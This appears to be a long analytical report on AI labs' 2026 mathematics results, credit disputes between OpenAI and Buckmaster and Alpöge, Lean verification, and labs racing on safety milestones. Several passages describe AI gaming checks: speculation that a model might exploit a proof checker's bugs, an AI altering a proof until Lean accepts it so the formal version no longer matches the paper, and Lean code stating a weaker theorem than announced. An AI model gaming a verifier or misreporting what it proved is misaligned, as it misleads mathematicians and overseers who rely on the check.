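The rumor was wrong in almost every detail. The public version was a "prediction" by the AI commentator Andrew Curran, viewed 3.4 million times, that Anthropic had solved Navier–Stokes with Claude and had sent the proof out for expert review. Elliot Glazer, who leads mathematics at the research group Epoch AI, tried to find the source. He heard that in the original story Claude had proved two conjectures true, Navier–Stokes and the Hodge conjecture. He said none of the people spreading the story at OpenAI could trace it to anyone outside the company.

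OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the company's search. OpenAI gave different versions of each problem to different groups of AI agents, which could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. It also gave them some easier problems, including the unforced Euler problem. Nearly 100 agents solved that one in about 50 hours, which surprised OpenAI's researchers.

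The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution. They pooled the most useful ideas from different groups and switched to a further-trained version of the model when it became available. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, spent a further 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and checking it.

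OpenAI's executives told reporters that the Navier–Stokes work had cost "millions of dollars" (Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*). The programmer Simon Willison estimated that the text the agents produced across all the problems would have cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price (Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*). Navier–Stokes accounted for about 130 billion of the 300 billion tokens (the small chunks of text by which labs charge), so its share would be about $6.5 million. That fits the executives' description, though OpenAI's own costs for an internal model could be quite different.

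### Did OpenAI know the method?

Despite the angry posts, the two sides agree on several points. OpenAI recognizes the priority of Buckmaster and Alpöge for forced Euler, who don't claim to have solved the full Navier–Stokes problem. Both sides say OpenAI began its search after hearing about someone else's work. Altman wrote that the company had heard Anthropic's models had solved a Millennium problem and was curious whether its own models could too.

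Buckmaster and OpenAI disagree about how much OpenAI had heard about his work with Alpöge. Buckmaster said Alpöge had received tips that someone had told OpenAI about their progress. He became more suspicious when Bubeck told him that the new proof used a force, because he knew of almost nobody else taking that approach. OpenAI said neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before publication.

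OpenAI's use of a force is weak evidence that it knew the pair's method. Versions C and D allow a force, and an agent told to look for a breakdown would have good reason to use everything the rules allow. Agents with a stored copy of the internet could presumably have read Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published papers. But human specialists had read the same rules for 26 years and mostly ignored the force. Kevin Bryan, an economist at the University of Toronto who otherwise defended OpenAI, wrote that it had pursued its approach partly because of rumors about a strategy that might work. He gave no source, and his claim goes further than anything OpenAI has acknowledged.

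The proofs' similarity is also in dispute. At a press briefing on September 8, Bubeck said that OpenAI's model had solved Euler by totally different means. But Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that the model's Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's. After starting to read that proof, Alpöge thought it looked more like another, unpublished Euler proof that he and Buckmaster had. Since both sides built on the same earlier work, the proofs could resemble each other without any leak.

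Bubeck and Buckmaster had a smaller disagreement over how much people had helped. Bubeck's first message to Alpöge described a proof found "with very little human input." Buckmaster said this turned out to be untrue, because a whole team had worked on it. Bubeck answered that nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, so they could not have contributed much to the mathematics. OpenAI's description is consistent with both accounts. Its staff steered the work a lot by choosing problems, moving agents around and passing ideas between groups, but may have supplied little or none of the mathematics.

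### Did the model learn from their drafts?

Buckmaster and Alpöge put their drafts into Codex throughout the project, so OpenAI's computers held their unpublished work. Buckmaster asked whether the new model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. He says OpenAI told him the model did not look up user data. When he asked again about training, he says, OpenAI didn't answer.

On September 8 OpenAI said nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It added that "de-identified data derived from their usage of our products" was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. Brown said nobody had looked at the pair's prompts and that the model ran on high-security computers without live access to the web.

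Buckmaster then pointed out that OpenAI had trained the model after he and Alpöge found their result, and asked whether it was ethical to use a customer's data to scoop the customer. Their drafts could therefore have been in the training data, but a model trained in late August would not necessarily have learned from anything written that month. Popular AI (2026) reported in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* that, as of September 13, there was no evidence that the model had been trained on their private work.

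Some of this should be easy to check. OpenAI says it doesn't train on business customers' data by default, and people with personal accounts can opt out. So, as TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* points out, it matters which products and plans the pair used and whether OpenAI's terms allowed training on that data. The agents' logs would also help, if OpenAI released them. Even if the drafts were in the training data, it would be hard to show that they affected the proof.

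### The offer of a joint release

OpenAI says it contacted Buckmaster and Alpöge after Lean had confirmed its proof, believing that they had solved Navier–Stokes too. It offered to release the results together and recognize their priority. In his first message, Bubeck promised that all the academic accolades would go to them and offered to share everything, including the prompts. OpenAI learned only in later conversations that they had solved Euler instead.

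That left the two sides with different results to announce and no obvious way to share the credit. According to Buckmaster, OpenAI made two proposals. Under one, the pair would publish their Euler proof and OpenAI would publish its Navier–Stokes result the next day. Under the other, Buckmaster alone would write a paper presenting the Navier–Stokes result and acknowledge that OpenAI's model had found it. He turned both down. Altman, however, says OpenAI was willing to let the pair go first, suggest that they receive the Clay prize, and make Buckmaster lead author of a rewritten proof.

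The bitterest disagreement is about Alpöge, who was not on the calls. Buckmaster wrote that Bubeck "twice asserted that he wanted Levent removed from authorship" and complained that Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck replied that he "never ever" asked to remove Alpöge's name from Alpöge's own work. He says he was talking about the paper on OpenAI's proof, which he thought an Anthropic employee should not author. He also says the pair had admitted to using internal Anthropic models for Euler, so he couldn't treat Alpöge as an independent academic.

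In both accounts, OpenAI wanted to keep Alpöge off the Navier–Stokes paper. The accounts differ on whether that was an insult or a reasonable precaution between competitors. Alpöge wrote that he would have been happy to collaborate and didn't care about authorship of that step. He was put off by hearing that OpenAI had offered a Millennium Prize if he came off the paper.

Buckmaster says that when he threatened to go public, Bubeck asked, "Why would you ruin your career?" Buckmaster took this as a threat. Bubeck apologized for what he called an "extremely poor choice of words" and said he had retracted the remark immediately. He said he was reacting to slander and to a threat to take unfounded accusations to the press. He also complained that Alpöge had refused repeated invitations to the meetings, which made him feel he was negotiating with Anthropic by proxy. Altman wrote that Bubeck and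 his colleagues had acted with integrity throughout. No independent party has investigated what was said.

In the genome race, a mediator got two rivals with drafts of the same genome to announce together. Buckmaster and OpenAI had two days, no mediator and different theorems. OpenAI had already finished, so Buckmaster could not gain time by agreeing.

OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the Clay prize, which the institute considers awarding only after publication in an approved outlet and at least two years of scrutiny. Voss (2026) reported in *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof* that 25 Fields medalists signed an open letter on September 11 criticizing the labs' haste.

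### How a rumor can start a race

A rumor that someone has solved a problem can set off an expensive search, even if it has no technical content. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a search costs a lab $6.5 million and being first would be worth $50 million to it. If the lab thinks its model has a 2 percent chance of success, the search is worth only $1 million on average, so the lab shouldn't run it. Hearing that a rival has solved the problem with a similar model might raise the lab's estimate to 30 percent, which would make the search worth $15 million. The lab should then start immediately, because the rival may publish any day.

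The rumor that reached OpenAI didn't have to be accurate to be a reason to try the problem. If Glazer heard correctly, the original version said Claude had proved that fluids stay smooth, which is the opposite of the actual answer. Willison compares this with computer security, where hearing that a program has an unpatched flaw is now enough for someone to set AI agents looking for it.

OpenAI also didn't need to be confident at the start. Brown said that the researchers "didn't expect it to solve any" of the problems, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). They could search broadly at first, then concentrate their computing power on Navier–Stokes once unforced Euler was solved. The rumor prompted the search, but the lab's own early success seems to have justified most of the spending.

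OpenAI might have tried these problems soon anyway, because its new model was doing unusually well on mathematics. In that case the rumor affected the date more than the outcome. The mathematician Terence Tao saw no obstacle in principle to extending Buckmaster and Alpöge's method to Navier–Stokes. Alex Gerko, who funds a prize for AI mathematics, thought the same result was only a few months away on an ordinary budget. If so, the millions of dollars OpenAI spent brought the result forward by a few months.

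In an ordinary scoop, both teams have worked on the problem for a long time. Hearing that Irvine had finished would not have let Leiden's biologists start from nothing and catch up in a week. But OpenAI started 17 days after Buckmaster and Alpöge had their Euler proof, and overtook them on the larger problem four days later.

OpenAI could do so because it had much more labor to put into the problem. No biology laboratory can increase its staff a hundredfold over a weekend. If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have done 880,000 hours of work, or about 100 years of continuous work. The true figure is lower because OpenAI added the agents gradually.

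This changes when researchers are most at risk of being beaten to publication. A structural biologist who has finished a structure and deposited it is mostly safe, since few rivals are close enough to publish first. Buckmaster and Alpöge were most exposed at what is normally the safest stage, the weeks they spent making their finished mathematics readable, because news of a finished proof spreads faster than news of an attempt. Keeping the method secret would not have protected them completely, since knowing that a result existed was enough for rivals to start searching.

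OpenAI was both their rival and their supplier. Buckmaster was paying it for a tool that held his drafts, while it had a stronger model that he could not use. When he wrote to OpenAI on September 3, its agents had already been searching for two days. According to his statement, OpenAI replied by offering him computing power and asking for details so that the two sides could avoid competing.

Unlike the loser of an ordinary race, Buckmaster and Alpöge did publish a result first, on forced Euler, and OpenAI acknowledged this the same day. But they lost most of the public's attention and the chance to take the next step themselves. Their announcement also seems to have hurried Anima Anandkumar of Caltech. Within three hours, she announced that her group had found a singularity in the unforced Euler equations, and said she had just seen Buckmaster's post. Tao noted that her group had not yet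 rigorously shown that the singularity was stable.

### Firsts announced from October to December 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic kept announcing major results that autumn, two of them only two days apart.

- **October 26:** OpenAI released a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of another Millennium Prize problem. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November, but objected in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind it.
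- **November 20:** Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed, which he had found with Claude. The community that maintains Lean certified it the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).
- **November 24:** OpenAI released solutions to what Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls the two big open problems in optimization. One is a faster kind of algorithm for linear programming, a standard method for allocating resources. The other disproves a conjecture about the shortest paths along the edges of many-dimensional shapes.
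- **December 2:** Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) describes the counterexample.
- **December 4:** OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that match the four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

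## If a computer can check the proof, what does haste still damage?

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to 17 million lines of Lean. A person reading one line every ten seconds without a break would need more than five years to finish it, but Lean's users certified it the day after he released it. Referees can take months or years to check a difficult proof, so a quick and reliable check removes one of the main dangers of announcing early, that the result is wrong, but the other dangers remain.

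### What a Lean check establishes

A formal proof, such as one in Lean, spells out every step down to the axioms. Writing one used to be slow. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that formalizing the proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human labor. In 2026 AI took over much of this work. Anthropic produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days.

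Lean checks proofs with a small program called the kernel. The kernel accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms or from something it has already accepted. If the kernel works properly, a theorem whose proof it accepts holds exactly as the code states it.

A person still has to confirm that the code states the intended theorem. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a two-line example of code that doesn't. It says that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ. This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement is false, so Lean would reject any proof of it. A true statement that is weaker than the intended one is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a valid proof of it and nothing will look wrong.

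How hard this is to confirm depends on the theorem. The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case, because experts had already vetted a statement of it in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. When Buzzard wrote, a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem, relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has used AI to formalize the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. The meaning of its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them carefully.

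### How Lean's users checked the Riemann proof

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, lists the reasons Lean's users certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent programs had confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved was exactly the one in Mathlib. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, had accepted the proof.

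Much of the checking took only hours. Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a timed log, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). All 175,187 modules of code had compiled by 16:43 UTC on the day of release, and Lean's kernel had accepted every one by about 18:17. An independent checker then took 28 minutes to check the whole proof and accepted it at 19:05. Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose model had found the proof, which would be a concern if nobody else had been checking.

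Lean's users want several checkers because any one of them may have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people wondered whether a model might exploit one instead of producing a real proof. Breitner has not seen a model try this unless someone asked it to. He also wrote one of the checkers that Lean's users ran on the Riemann proof. That checker comes with a formal proof that, assuming standard set theory, it can never accept a false proof.

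Even a perfect check covers only the Lean code. Labs usually also publish a paper in ordinary mathematical language, and an AI translates its argument into Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the AI can change the argument until Lean accepts it. They say this happened with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, where the Lean version does not correspond to the written one. The theorem would still be true, but the paper that people learn from could contain mistakes that no program has caught.

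### Who gets credit for the earlier work?

The Yang–Mills proof took about a month to assess. OpenAI sent it without being asked to the expert committee, which the physicist David Gross chairs. In early November, the committee was still checking that the definitions in the Lean code matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

On November 25, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, reported two shortcomings. The formal theorem that OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. This kind of error is dangerous because the proof is valid but proves slightly the wrong thing. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

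The other shortcoming was the missing credit for the earlier human work behind the proof. Lean could not have caught this, because a Lean proof records which theorems a result depends on but not who first thought of the approach.

If Merton was right that recognition is the only property scientists keep in a discovery, a missing citation takes that property from the scientists who should have been cited. Adding the citation later may not fully restore it, because millions of people may hear that an AI has solved a famous problem, and very few will read the corrected references.

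Mathematicians had already complained about missing credit in OpenAI's August results and in its Navier–Stokes paper. Haste is a likely cause, since an expert needs time to trace where an idea came from. But a model may use an idea without any record of its source, and then a few more weeks would help only if people spent them looking for that source.

### The release of October 6, 2026

OpenAI published its largest batch of results on one day in October. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an internal model produced them, using about as much computing per result as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) collected the main figures four days later.

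| | |
|---|---|
| Open problems the model tried | About 4,000 |
| Problems with a result | 372 |
| Manuscripts | 722 |
| Problems that OpenAI says it fully solved | 63% of the 372 |
| Problems it says it solved in special cases | 27% of the 372 |
| Results with a complete Lean proof | 42% |
| Manuscripts withdrawn | 3 |
| Proofs that needed repairs | 14 |

OpenAI withdrew the three manuscripts less than 24 hours after posting them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The cause was a sign error that a Lean proof would have exposed, but none of the three had one. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in mathematics at this level, but three is probably an undercount, because hardly anyone had read the other papers by then. OpenAI warned that some results without Lean proofs "could have issues," according to *OpenAI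 Math Collection* (2026).

The more problems a lab tries, the less its unchecked proofs can be trusted, because each attempt is another chance to produce a wrong proof that looks right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model solves 360 of 4,000 problems and writes a convincing but wrong proof for one in a hundred of the others. That makes 36 wrong proofs, so one in eleven of its announced results would be false. Lean would catch all 36 if the formal statements were right.

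Unchecked results can also build on one another. One paper in the release answers a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, about whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions. Its proof depends on two other results from the release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. A mistake in either would leave a gap in the proof.

Lean code can also mislead readers. Buzzard reports that about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, or 13 percent, came with code that does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the code proves only a corollary from partway through the paper. OpenAI never said otherwise. It seemed to Buzzard that OpenAI published before some formalizations were complete, which is the most direct sign of haste in the release. More than a month later,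 nobody had systematically compared the formal statements with the papers.

### Proofs that people can't follow

The 372 results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. The proof has a Lean certificate. Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who has worked toward a proof for much of her career, read the paper that night and found it too badly written to follow without asking an OpenAI model to assemble basic claims scattered across its pages. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quotes her messages in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). She said the citations were often irrelevant, but she also thought there was a lot to learn from the paper.

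That is one reader's first impression from the day of release. But theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, quotes a blogger who found most of the papers hard to read, even for experts. According to the blogger, someone asked Claude for a better-written version of the Unique Games paper and got one. If that version is accurate, the poor writing was partly a choice. OpenAI had dated the paper September 23, so it had almost two weeks to ask a model for a clearer draft. It has since promised better citations and explanations in future releases, and money for workshops where people can study the results.

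Readers who get stuck usually write to a paper's author, but OpenAI named only itself as the author of each manuscript, as the mathematician Benjamin Friedman notes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Friedman believes results that Lean has checked, but calls doing so "basically an appeal to authority," because he can't say he knows a theorem is true until he has studied the proof and convinced himself.

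Seven of Lean's strongest supporters also worry about speed. Their paper, *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), responds to calls to translate the whole subject into code as quickly as possible. They like the goal but think doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

### The declaration of the 25 Fields medalists

In their open letter of September 11, the 25 Fields medalists wrote that the aims of AI companies are severely misaligned with those of mathematicians. More than 7,200 people had signed the letter by September 16.

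The medalists say mathematicians value a famous problem because solving one has usually required a new idea. Other mathematicians then discuss and simplify that idea until students can learn it, sometimes decades later. An answer is therefore mainly a sign that somebody has understood something. The medalists argue that AI companies use open problems to measure their models, which makes the number of answers the goal. If the companies produce true-or-false answers ever faster, they may do so without gaining the understanding that an answer used to signal, and may use up the problems on which students learn to do research.

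The 25 Fields medalists also object to haste directly. According to the summary of their declaration in 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), some announcements were too rushed to leave time to write up the proof properly, work out which of its ideas were new or cite earlier work, and this has raised serious problems of attribution and plagiarism.

OpenAI's October statement partly supports the claim about measurement, since it describes mathematics as a way to evaluate the company's internal models. The medalists also hurried, and Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, regretted that they had not had time to consult more widely, but thought the matter too urgent to wait. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI only a few months earlier.

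### Replies to the declaration

Timothy Gowers, another Fields medalist, thinks mathematics faces a crisis and agreed with much of the declaration, but he did not sign it. He explains in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026) that mathematicians lie on a spectrum between those who solve problems in order to understand and those who seek understanding in order to solve problems. Gowers places himself among the many who might read the declaration as calling their temperament wrong, and he feared that the dispute would divide the field. He discloses that OpenAI has given him early and free access to models but has never paid him.

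His objection applies to the declaration's claim about what mathematics is for. It does not weaken the complaint about attribution, because someone who cares only about solving problems can still want credit for solving one.

Timothy Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, rejects more of the declaration. He argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully understood, and that no individual can absorb the whole classification of finite simple groups. He sees a computer-checked proof as one more tool they can build on. He adds that finding longitude at sea was once a great scientific challenge, and nobody regrets that satellites now do it. Nguyen accepts that AI will upset a system that gives prestige to whoever first solves a hard problem, but does not see that as a reason to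 hold AI back.

The comparison works well for people who only want to use a theorem, but less well for mathematicians looking for the next idea, who need to know why the theorem is true. Nguyen also doesn't address missing credit.

M. Levent Doğan, whose reply appears beside Nguyen's, criticizes universities. For decades they have rewarded people for producing papers, so he finds it strange that mathematicians now blame machines for producing them efficiently. He also sees no reason why anyone should have expected companies to share mathematicians' aims. The priority rule is part of what he is criticizing, since it gives little credit to whoever explains an answer best.

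Aaronson thinks the position that nobody should solve open problems with AI is untenable. He says that people who hold it have not shown how holding back would benefit the public, that anyone is entitled to try a mathematical problem, and that nobody could enforce a ban once these abilities spread. But he wants mathematicians to press the companies to behave better, and he wants human understanding to stay at the center of the field. He expects that if people understood the ideas in all 372 results, they would find new uses for them, some practical.

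The medalists' argument about students seems to favor the idea that labs should leave open problems alone, and the replies are strongest against that idea. None of the replies justifies announcing a result before the lab has found out whose work the result builds on.

### What a fast check does to the pressure to rush

In Hill and Stein's model, quality improves gradually as scientists work, and those who fear a rival stop too early. When a proof is checked in Lean, its correctness is settled as soon as the check succeeds, but attribution and explanation still take time, so haste can still damage them.

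The earlier worked example can be extended to cover this. Suppose a checked proof earns a share *c* of the possible credit at once. The rest comes only as the researcher traces sources and writes a clear account, which is 1 − e^(−*m*) complete after *m* years. With the same discount rate *r*, and a rival who publishes at rate *h* and would take everything, the researcher's expected reward is

e^(−*rm*) × e^(−*hm*) × [*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − e^(−*m*))]

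This is largest when (1 − *c*)e^(−*m*) equals (*r* + *h*)/(1 + *r* + *h*). If *c* is above 1/(1 + *r* + *h*), the researcher does best by publishing immediately.

| Share of credit that a checked proof earns at once | Sources and explanation completed, no rival | Sources and explanation completed, with a rival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 63% |
| 50% | 82% | 25% |
| 70% | 70% | 0% |

The numbers are invented, but the reason for the pattern is general. Once a computer has checked the proof, a researcher gains less by waiting but still risks just as much. A fast check therefore prevents wrong results but makes people hurry more over everything it doesn't cover.

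Labs probably belong near the bottom of the table. A checked answer to a famous problem already shows investors what a model can do, and a careful list of references adds little to that. Individual mathematicians may be moving toward the bottom too. OpenAI overtook Buckmaster and Alpöge while they were making their Euler proof readable. In November, Alpöge released the Riemann proof as a Lean library, and Lean's users said they looked forward to other mathematicians helping to explain its ideas. Being overtaken on the Euler proof gave any mathematician a reason to publish the code before a readable version, though nothing shows that this was why Alpöge did so.

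Some of this damage should be easier to repair than the damage from a rushed protein structure, because anyone who wants to explain a checked proof can start from the proof itself and use AI to help. But the work still falls on people who had no part in the announcement, as it did with cold fusion.

### Which AI claims have no such check?

Lean can check only mathematics that someone has written in Lean, and more than half of the October results had no complete Lean proof. Lean also can't check a lab's account of how it got a result, such as how much people helped, how many attempts failed or whether a customer's drafts were in the training data. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the October proofs, so outsiders have to trust most of its account.

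Most AI announcements don't involve proofs. Outsiders can't rerun a benchmark on an internal model, and a good score on fixed tasks doesn't show that the model will do well on different work. Tests can show only that a program runs correctly in the cases somebody tried. A claim to have found a new drug or material needs laboratory experiments, and more computing power can't make those quick. Nobody can check a forecast, such as OpenAI's plan for an automated researcher by 2028, until the date arrives.

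Claims about safety are among the hardest to check. A lab that says a safeguard works is claiming that it holds against everything users and attackers might try, including methods nobody has thought of yet. Testers can disprove the claim by breaking the safeguard, but if they fail, they may not have had enough time.

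## Do labs race on safety too, and does racing weaken it?

Labs also compete to reach safety milestones, which are publicly announced firsts in protecting against harm from AI, such as a new safeguard, test or commitment. They do this even though outsiders can rarely check their claims. In four major cases since 2023, one lab announced a milestone and a rival followed within months or days.

| Milestone | First lab | Who followed | Main cost to the first lab |
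|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI after three months, Google DeepMind after eight | Little at the time |
| Stricter safeguards against help with biological weapons | Anthropic, May 2025 | OpenAI after eight weeks | Extra computing, and harmless questions blocked by mistake |
| Withholding a new flagship because of its hacking ability | Anthropic, April 2026 | OpenAI after one week, with wider access | About nine weeks of general sales |
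| Publishing a measure of progress in training, to help set limits | OpenAI, November 2026 | Anthropic within two weeks | Rivals learn how far along it is |

### What does a lab gain by being first?

A company that lets an AI agent work in its files can't inspect the agent's safeguards, so it has to rely partly on the lab's reputation. A lab known for caution may win over customers such as banks and hospitals, which would suffer badly from a mistake.

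Responsible practices also seem to attract recruits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that many of its hires joined because of one. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. He calls this a "race to the top."

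A lab that acts first can also influence later rules, because officials who need a standard may start from an existing one. In April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both working with US government agencies to decide who should have access to their models for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026).

None of these benefits depends on the safeguard working. But as with capability milestones, a step is better evidence that a lab is careful if a careless lab would be less willing to take it. Any lab can publish a promise, but a careless one is less likely to leave a finished model unsold, or to annoy paying customers with a filter that sometimes blocks harmless questions. A lab might also do these things for publicity.

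### The first safety frameworks, 2023 and 2024

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on September 19, 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic promised stronger protections for models that crossed certain thresholds, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon. It credited ARC Evals, the testing group that later became METR, with key insights behind the idea.

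OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. A few days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish their own. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an otherwise critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that the other leading companies followed Anthropic's example. The order of events fits that claim, but governments were also pressing labs to publish such policies. Before its own summit in November 2023, Britain had asked leading labs to publish theirs.

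Anyone could read the frameworks, but outsiders had little way to tell whether a lab was following its own. The labs also had to give up little to follow them in 2023, because they didn't think their models were close to the most dangerous thresholds.

### Stricter safeguards in 2025

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, the first time it had applied that level. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections*, the company had not yet determined whether the model needed these protections, but it could no longer clearly rule out the need and preferred to practice before they became essential.

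Some of the new measures dealt with misuse. Programs called classifiers checked users' questions and the model's answers as they appeared, and blocked a narrow range of material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Other measures were meant to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make the model work. For example, Anthropic limited how fast data could leave its secure systems. The weights are so large that copying them under this limit would take a long time, which gives security staff a chance to notice.

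Anthropic said the classifiers used a moderate amount of extra computing and might occasionally block legitimate questions. Outsiders could test the classifiers by trying to get around them, and Anthropic paid people who succeeded. The security measures were much harder to check. Eight days before the launch, Anthropic had narrowed its security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, which made the standard easier to meet.

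OpenAI took a similar step on July 17 with ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI had rated "High" for biological risk. OpenAI said in its *ChatGPT agent system card* that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but was taking precautions anyway. It did the same for GPT-5 in August. That month, Google also reported that one of its models had reached an early warning level for biological weapons.

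Outsiders had more evidence to judge by here than with the frameworks. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested ChatGPT agent, according to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*. In *Risky Business*, the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative recommended OpenAI's approach as an example for other developers.

OpenAI may have copied Anthropic, but the evidence is mixed. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, an independent review, found that the agent did about as well on OpenAI's tests of dangerous abilities as o3, which OpenAI had released in April without a "High" rating. This suggests that OpenAI's judgment had changed more than its models had, and Anthropic's example may have been one reason. But OpenAI had warned in June that it expected its upcoming models to reach the "High" level. The two labs were building similar models at the same time, so they could have reached the same conclusion independently,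 as scientists often do.

### Claude Mythos Preview, 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it did not plan to release to the public. The model was unusually good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a program that gave it to major technology companies and more than 40 other organizations so they could fix their software before attackers had models as good. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. The free use presumably cost Anthropic less than $100 million, because labs normally charge more than their models cost to run.

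Anthropic had to show that the flaws were real without telling attackers about the ones nobody had fixed. For many of the unfixed flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a description of the flaw. Nobody can work out the description from the code. Once a flaw is fixed, Anthropic can publish the description, and anyone can recompute the code to confirm that Anthropic had written that description by April 7. Like Leiden's sealed deposit in the Protein Data Bank, this proves the date without revealing the finding.

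By May 22, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to jixiaxue 知识库's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a Chinese summary of Anthropic's progress report. Human reviewers checked about 1,750 of the flaws that Mythos Preview reported in open-source software and found that 91 percent were real. Mozilla found 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found in a previous version. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated network attacks. Outsiders therefore confirmed much of what Anthropic had said about the model's abilities.

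Fixing the flaws went much more slowly. Of 1,094 serious flaws reviewers had confirmed in open-source software, Anthropic had told maintainers about only 530, and 65 had a fix and a public notice. In November, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 fixes in Anthropic's public list and 4,866 further flaws that Anthropic had reported, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic said it would steadily shift its support toward fixing flaws.

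Which lab was first depends on how the step is described. heise's *After Anthropic Mythos* reports that OpenAI had started Trusted Access for Cyber, a program for vetted security specialists, in February. Anthropic was the first to keep a new flagship from the public because of the model's hacking ability. A week later, OpenAI added a less restricted model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to its program. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to give verified users wider access than Anthropic had.

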